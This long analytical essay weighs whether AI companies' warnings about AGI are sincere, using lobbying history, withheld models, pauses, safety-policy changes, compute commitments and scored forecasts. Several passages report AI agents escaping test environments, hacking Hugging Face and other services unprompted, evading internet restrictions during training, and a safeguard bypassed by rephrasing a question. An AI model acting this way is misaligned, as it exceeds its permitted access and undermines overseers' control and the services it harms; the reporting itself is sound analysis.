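Recursive self-improvement is the hard case for Arbel and Tokson, because it might widen a lead of a few months until nobody could close it, which would give the race a finish line after all. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Anthropic's prospectus describes models doing more and more of the company's research, which makes the question much less theoretical but doesn't settle it. Even if the race did have a finish line, Arbel and Tokson would still object that the winner might be unable to control what it had built.

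#### What companies got for it

Altman seems to have tried the argument early. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later decided "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in the Senate in 2018, warning that restricting American work on facial recognition could mean falling behind Chinese companies.

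Military suppliers won large contracts while they were making the same case. Palantir, which sells data systems to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, got a $249 million deal. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, though it might have grown that much anyway, since ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period.

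Politicians adopted the idea of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress proposed a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, and that the administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centers and discouraging state AI laws, which covers much of what OpenAI had requested.

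Companies have used the argument that America must beat China to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic says that America will win by keeping advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Biden administration took a position like Anthropic's, and the Trump administration has moved toward Nvidia's. Each company's position is suspiciously close to its business plan, although Anthropic can argue that its position also follows from its forecasts. Withholding chips makes sense if AGI is near and will be decisive, while selling them looks harmless if AGI is distant.

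The argument doesn't always work, either. The moratorium on state laws had China behind it and got one vote in the Senate. The people who spread the race story also include some who were selling nothing. Transformer traces part of the Biden policy to researchers worried about AGI and to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. (It discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.)

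### The comparison with tobacco

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril compares the AI industry with tobacco, mainly to contrast the tobacco method of casting doubt on present harm with a newer method of pointing to future harm. He notes that Meta and YouTube still use the tobacco method in court, where their experts have argued that the evidence for addictive design is too weak. He cites Musk's hyperloop, a high-speed transport idea from 2013, as a precedent for the newer method. He says Musk promoted the hyperloop to stop a railway in California, but the state went on building the railway.

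O'Sullivan's best evidence is the timing. A European Commission document from 2021 and an American one from 2016 discuss the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. O'Sullivan sees the same shift in President Biden's 2023 executive order, saying it mentioned civil rights and labor but kept its strongest provisions for other matters.

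That sequence is consistent with companies using talk of the future to distract officials, but it leaves out 2022. OpenAI asked for the changes it cared about that year, while officials were still talking about discrimination and deepfakes, and it did so by reassuring them, roughly as tobacco companies did. Kayser-Bril would have a stronger case if he accused the companies of playing down AI's present risks rather than playing up its future ones.

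The private records of tobacco companies and OpenAI also differ. Tobacco executives knew from their own research that cigarettes caused disease while they told the public that the question was open. OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about the danger of AI in much the same terms as they later used in public, so the warnings, whatever their other faults, are not the same kind of lie.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws a more practical lesson from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. It favors binding rules on contact between governments and companies to manage conflicts of interest. Such rules would be useful whether a company was exaggerating a danger or hiding one.

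Tobacco also offers a parallel that Kayser-Bril doesn't use. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the law that put American tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would lock in Marlboro's lead, since new brands would struggle to become known. The law probably did help Philip Morris. A license that only established AI companies can obtain could help them in the same way. SB 53 is much less likely to do so, because publishing a safety framework doesn't stop a competitor from taking Anthropic's customers.

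## What companies do when it costs them

A company can ask for a safety law for little more than its lobbyists' fees. It loses far more by withholding a product, stopping a training run or turning away a large customer, and AI companies have recently done all three, citing the dangers of their technology. Whether such an action works as a costly signal depends on what the company gave up, who bore the loss, and what it got in return, including publicity. It also depends on which belief is in question, because a company can be certain that its model is good at hacking and have no idea when AGI will arrive.

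### Two withheld models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version. It said people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It released a much smaller version immediately and larger ones in May and August, gave some research partners early access, and released the full model in November.

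Anima Anandkumar, a researcher at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing it. In August two young researchers from Brown University trained and published their own copy of GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said that people found the model's writing convincing but that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted at the start that it might be wrong, so this outcome doesn't show bad faith.

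OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the full GPT-2 model in 2019. It had no product to sell, so it lost no revenue, and much of the burden fell on researchers who wanted to study the model. The decision also led newspapers around the world to write about a text generator that its makers considered too dangerous to release. OpenAI created a for-profit company in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. An ambitious lab with no fear of GPT-2 would have had good reason to do the same, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI believed the model was dangerous.

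Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, but kept it from the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to repair their systems before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay five times the price of its best public model.

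Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had revenue to lose, since many businesses would have paid for Mythos, but it may have lost less than it appears. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on costly short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. A company that is short of chips can't serve every customer, and reserving a scarce model for a few dozen important ones is a sensible way to ration it. The publicity was also well timed. By June, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation close to $1 trillion and filed confidentially to sell shares, and Scientific American reported that skeptics saw its startling announcements as business strategy.

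Outside evidence supports Anthropic better than it supported OpenAI in 2019. The British government's AI Security Institute had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished at all. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The security company AISLE objected that small, freely available models could spot some of the flaws Mythos found if pointed at the right piece of code, so Anthropic may have exaggerated how unusual Mythos was. Within about three months, however, a competitor's models did the kind of thing Anthropic feared. In July, without anyone asking them to, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

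Anthropic described the danger differently once it threatened sales. It released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That month the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reports that researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, got Fable to reveal information about software flaws just by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon then went to the White House. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives backed it in an open letter, calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

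They may well have been right, and the dispute was over one way around Fable's safeguards, not everything Mythos could do. But Anthropic stressed how exceptional its model was when that brought it attention, and how ordinary the ability was when a frightening description led to it losing two products. Either motivated belief or an honest assessment of two different situations would produce that pattern.

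### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced this on August 18. New monitoring added roughly $20 of computing for every $100 of model use that OpenAI monitored.

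OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its investors ultimately bore that cost. But Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability and described the safeguards the model would need. OpenAI had delayed the release because of this danger, but it released Astra on September 3.

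A company that wasn't worried about AI causing human extinction might well have paused in August too. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, which was reason enough to stop. The company had to consider lawsuits and investigations, and a second break-in would have looked much worse. Altman did also give a broader reason, though. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden".

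The second pause is better evidence, because OpenAI reacted more strongly to a smaller event. An AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, which made it awkward to admit to another escape. Still, eleven days is short, and OpenAI has since used the pause to argue for limits on the whole industry, describing it as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

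Both pauses suggest that OpenAI doubts its control over the models it already has. They are poor evidence about its AGI forecasts, since a company that expects AGI in thirty years could have the same doubts.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, before the Hugging Face break-in put every lab under pressure to do something similar. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell. Few customers would have noticed the change, so a company that was mainly after publicity would have chosen something more visible.

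### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, but signing did not require anyone to slow anything down.

In September Amodei turned the phrase into a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated so fanatically that he feared what more capable ones might do. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

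1. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It had set a similar condition in June, when its in-house institute wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted by Lawfare).

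A company risks little by making a conditional promise if nobody expects the condition to be met. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry-wide pause would cost Anthropic $5 billion, that it sees a 2% chance of everyone agreeing, and that pausing alone would certainly cost it $20 billion. The offer's expected cost is then $100 million, which many companies would accept for the goodwill. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never take part. Musk later endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", but Grech (2026) observes in *Dario Is Right* that he gave up nothing by doing so. Two days after the essay came out, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy", which made government help with the second step look less likely.

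A sincere company might set the same condition, just as a sincere signer of the 2023 pause letter might have refused to pause alone. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. So the condition is weak evidence of whether a company is worried.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A leader has a selfish reason to like limits that bind everyone, since they help preserve its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may help persuade governments and rivals, but it also means the plan would not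 be much of a sacrifice if everyone adopted it.

Letting in outside evaluators is a more serious commitment. They may see things a company would rather hide, so the promise is riskier for a careless company than for a careful one, as a useful signal should be. Anthropic made the promise shortly before selling shares, when a bad report would have hurt it most. Altman promised the same within hours, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. How much the arrangement reveals will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish.

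Amodei went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlines a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

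Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, tests that last claim against Anthropic's record. He concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft of an AI bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind, perhaps because of the criticism, but the private draft proposed weaker rules than his public essay did.

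In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the plan falls far short of what the danger requires. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is a convenient belief for someone who runs an AI company. If he really believes it, his conduct fits his beliefs much better than Lifland's standard would suggest.

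### Promises that companies loosened

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up, whether or not other companies did the same. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that commitments binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors kept advancing.

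Seven months later Karpf was describing Anthropic as the leader, and Amodei was warning of catastrophic damage from AI agents. Amodei asked for a delay across the industry, though he could have announced one at Anthropic on the same grounds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

OpenAI has made similar retreats. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and former employees told *Fortune* that the team never came close to getting the promised share. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without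 comparable safeguards.

OpenAI made an older promise in its 2018 charter that would have been the most expensive of all to keep. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has kept competing with everyone. It is the only judge of whether a rival is close enough and trustworthy enough, so it can say that none qualifies.

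These retreats suggest that the companies won't sacrifice much for safety, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that executives believe AGI is near. A company that expected AGI in two years and feared that a reckless rival would build it first would be under more pressure to drop a promise to pause than one that expected AGI in fifty years. The companies made most of these promises when they were easy to keep, so outsiders learned more once the promises began to constrain the companies. In several cases, the company then changed the terms.

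### Refusing the Pentagon

The same week it loosened its safety policy, Anthropic accepted a penalty to keep another promise. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk" if it did not give in by February 27, so Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, knew about the penalty when he refused.

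Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth's department imposed the designation. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reports. According to Nolan, a district court ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

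The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $16.28 billion Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The designation was the larger threat because it could also scare off private customers. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute might lead some of these customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Shareholders, including employees who owned shares, carried that risk. Anthropic also gained. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the deadline, and the refusal probably impressed recruits.

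Other companies' behavior suggests that a company with no objection would have signed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the two companies may have differed less over principle than over who would enforce the limits. A year before the dispute, Google had dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Anthropic's refusal is therefore strong evidence that its leaders cared about the two restrictions, and perhaps the best evidence in the company's record of sincere belief.

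But the refusal isn't evidence that they expect AGI soon. Amodei argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to choose weapons targets without a person, which is an odd point for a company to emphasize if it wants to exaggerate its products. The objection to surveillance doesn't depend on any view about human extinction either. The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic will keep its other promises under pressure, although the policy it rewrote that week suggests the opposite.

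### Does the spending prove belief?

Sarma and colleagues called the industry's investment in data centers skin in the game. Anthropic's prospectus details one company's bets. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's commitments at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) says a November 10 amendment reported a higher figure of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and extending to 2045.

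Very little of this is the decision-makers' own money. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its suppliers are financing part of the rest. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, finds that some of the companies that sell it computing are also its shareholders or lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover rent on chips and let interest accumulate instead of requiring cash payments. If the bet fails, the founders could lose most of the value of their shares, but they won't personally owe Google or Broadcom anything. Their control doesn't depend on the size of their investment either, because a special share with no economic rights gives them 50.1% of the vote in most shareholder decisions, according to the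 prospectus's cover pages.

Some of the commitments are also easier to escape than others.

| Commitment | Size | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion | Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it |
| Two agreements with SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
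| Conditional or terminable arrangements | $213.8 billion | They depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or someone may end them |

The cloud figures come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the others come from Cape Fear Advisors. The first row is about twice Anthropic's cash, so the company has taken a real risk. Its customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver.

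Ordinary demand could still justify much of the spending. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of its obligations to fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Through the end of 2030, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion, an average of roughly $106 billion a year. By Zinner's figures, its computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that ratio while spending $106 billion a year, it would need average annual revenue of about $193 billion, a little under three times its third-quarter pace. That growth would be difficult for most companies, but Anthropic's revenue had just grown fourteenfold in a year. An executive who expected Claude to become a very successful office tool but never AGI could have signed many of the same contracts.

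The spending is evidence against the most cynical version of the hype charge, that executives privately think their models are nearly useless, because nobody who believed that would promise three suppliers $276 billion. It also shows the limits of Amodei's confidence. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he bought less computing than his most optimistic forecasts might justify, because being wrong by even a year could bankrupt the company. That is reasonable for someone who thinks powerful AI is probably close but isn't sure of the date, and it is more cautious than his public talk of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

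A commitment that would lose money unless AGI arrived would be much better evidence of belief in AGI. Even Anthropic's backers have protected themselves against disappointing revenue. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic could meet without AGI by selling enough software.

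## Forecast records and surveys inside and outside the industry

Contracts are only indirect evidence of what executives believe, because a company can have many reasons to rent a data center. Dated predictions are more direct evidence, and the dates for several by AI executives have now passed. If self-interest distorts these predictions, the executives should usually err by expecting things too soon.

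### Predictions with deadlines

Most statements about AGI can't be checked because they lack a date, a clear milestone or both. The table lists some exceptions.

| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | 2028 | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed, judging by his own later testimony |
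| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months, AI might be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
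| Hassabis, by April 2025 | AGI within five years | About 2030 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Correct |

Musk made his prediction in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Altman made his in blog essays. The entry for Hassabis comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. *AI 2027* says that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

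In the spring of 2026, two years after his prediction, Musk told the court in Oakland that AI could be smarter than any human as soon as next year. Listeners can't learn when to expect AGI from a forecast that always stays a year away. Legg, by contrast, was still giving 2028 as his date in a 2023 interview. His forecast may be wrong, but anyone can check it against that date.

Altman's prediction about novel insights came true in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had generated a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. His prediction about agents is much harder to judge. Many programmers were using AI agents by the end of 2025, but he had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and he didn't define joining it.

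Anthropic's prediction is unusual because it is official. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, no other AI company seems to have an official date, and Anthropic is unlikely to meet its own. Anthropic was using Amodei's standard, the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Today's models plausibly meet that standard in mathematics, but not yet in most fields.

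Anthropic presented this forecast to the White House as an expectation and attributed it to Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In the essay, Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. He may have changed his mind in the five months between the two documents, but citing the essay hid the difference.

All three clear misses in the table were too early, but this is weak evidence of self-interest, because a forecast that something will happen within six months can only be wrong in that direction. Executives rarely forecast that something won't happen by a certain date, which is the kind of forecast that could err the other way. People also remember bold failures better than modest successes, so this short list can't establish how often executives are wrong.

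Private forecasts could also be too early. In a 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever made a forecast about robotics that turned out to be wrong. He stood to gain more computers, but he was not writing for the public.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his prediction about code on stage at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He didn't make clear whether he meant all code or only the code at companies like his, or how to measure it. In a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei*, one commenter rejected the number of lines as a measure because a simple script can produce many lines. Another thought lines were a natural measure, and probably the one Amodei had in mind.

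When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a poor source for exact figures, but the prediction missed by so much that the exact figures hardly matter. The prediction may have been closer for some kinds of programming. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of the code for the parts of websites and apps that users see.

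A more generous reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, news articles reported that he said AI was now writing 90% of it. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research accepts this as a reasonable summary of what he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, but doubts that the claim was true. If those doubts were right, Anthropic had not yet reached 90% when Amodei said it had, so his prediction was too early even on this reading.

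Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes a separate Anthropic study that puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's repository at over 80%. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things. By the higher figure, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company no more than a year after the deadline. Neither figure covers code written outside Anthropic.

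In March 2025, Amodei expected his prediction to come true within three to six months, but at Anthropic it took as long as 18. The error favored Anthropic, which sells a coding tool. Still, anyone who dismissed the prediction as fantasy at the time was also wrong, and might have been caught unprepared.

The share of code written by AI also overstates its share of the work. Zhou reports that Anthropic's agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply, and that employees now spend more time writing instructions and checking results. So people who took Amodei to mean that companies would soon need almost no programmers were further from the truth than those who took him literally.

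### How to score a forecast

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability *p* that something will happen, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is (*p* − *o*)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 people made predictions over four months. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance,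 and the experts in the field had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both groups did far worse than a coin toss would have. The result on a single question can be a fluke, though, so forecasters need a score averaged over many questions.

The Brier score also penalizes exaggeration. Suppose an executive believes a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving on time. If she says 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24. If she says 90%, it rises to 0.33, because the penalty for a confident miss is so large. In general, misreporting a belief increases the expected penalty by the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities, here 0.3² = 0.09. A published score would therefore give executives a reason to state their real AGI forecasts, as long as they cared about the score as much as they care about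 investors.

Measuring whether a forecaster leans toward optimism requires the average of *p* − *o* with its sign, because a bad Brier score doesn't show the direction of the errors. If an executive gives ten milestones a 90% chance each and five arrive on time, her average Brier score is 0.41 and her average error is +0.4, so she was too optimistic. The superforecasters' error on the Olympiad was −0.977, in the opposite direction.

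A sentence like Altman's about agents can't be scored this way. If the agents didn't arrive, he would score 0.09 if "may" meant 30% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Someone would also have to decide whether the agents had joined the workforce. An executive who wants credit for successes without blame for failures has reason to choose words like these, but a cautious person who has never thought in percentages will use them too.

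### Outsiders who expected too little

People outside the companies have underestimated AI in other cases besides the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Navier–Stokes is one of them, and it met the milestone about 14 years before 2040.

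Another forecast went out of date even faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the panel began a survey on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

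Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, used a model to predict how much AI would speed up AI research. In the model's most aggressive version, the chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November was below 4%. In November the group concluded from a METR report about Anthropic that this had happened.

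These misses by outsiders make it harder to blame the executives' errors entirely on money. On several important questions, the truth lay between the two groups' forecasts or closer to the executives'. Self-interest would be a more obvious explanation if outsiders had been right and executives too early. Outsiders may also have a bias of their own, because wrongly predicting a revolution is more embarrassing for a professor than missing one that most colleagues also missed. However, these cases may exaggerate how slow outsiders have been, since forecasting groups tend to publicize the results that surprised them most.

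The AI Futures Project's record looks different from Musk's because its dates have moved both earlier and later. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year, although its authors' median forecasts were later, and they subsequently pushed their dates further out. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and listed the evidence that had changed his mind. Readers can dispute that evidence, which they can't do when an executive gives only a date.

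### Comparing the same milestone

By late 2026, forecasts of AGI seemed to differ by more than twenty years. Some of that difference comes from forecasters using "AGI" for different milestones, so comparing their dates requires first comparing the milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
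| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

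The first milestone doesn't conflict with the panel's date, because it concerns only AI research and could arrive long before AI can do a lawyer's or a nurse's paperwork. The milestone about top experts does conflict with the panel's date, because the AI Futures Project expects it much sooner than the panel expects AI to beat a very good professional, even though it demands more skill.

The panel's definition was stricter in other ways. The AI had to be on sale at a limited price and handle at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, so one stubborn profession could delay the date for years. The institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI existed, and agreement could come late. (A footnote gives a different definition, in which AI outperforms the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

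These differences are too small to explain the gap, so the forecasts really do disagree. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which works out to roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The November update gave something similar or harder at least a 35% chance before 2028.

Timing explains part of it, because the panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes result and METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call that report the biggest single reason for their new dates. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a speedup factor of 1.7 and projected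 it forward in several ways. Most of these projections gave dates in 2027, and one gave mid-2028.

The group acknowledges that one projection relies on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic. Another extends a graph that Anthropic published about its own research. The group has no product to sell, but its new forecast depends heavily on what is happening inside Anthropic, which does. The forecast could still be right, but Anthropic's statements and the group's dates aren't independent evidence.

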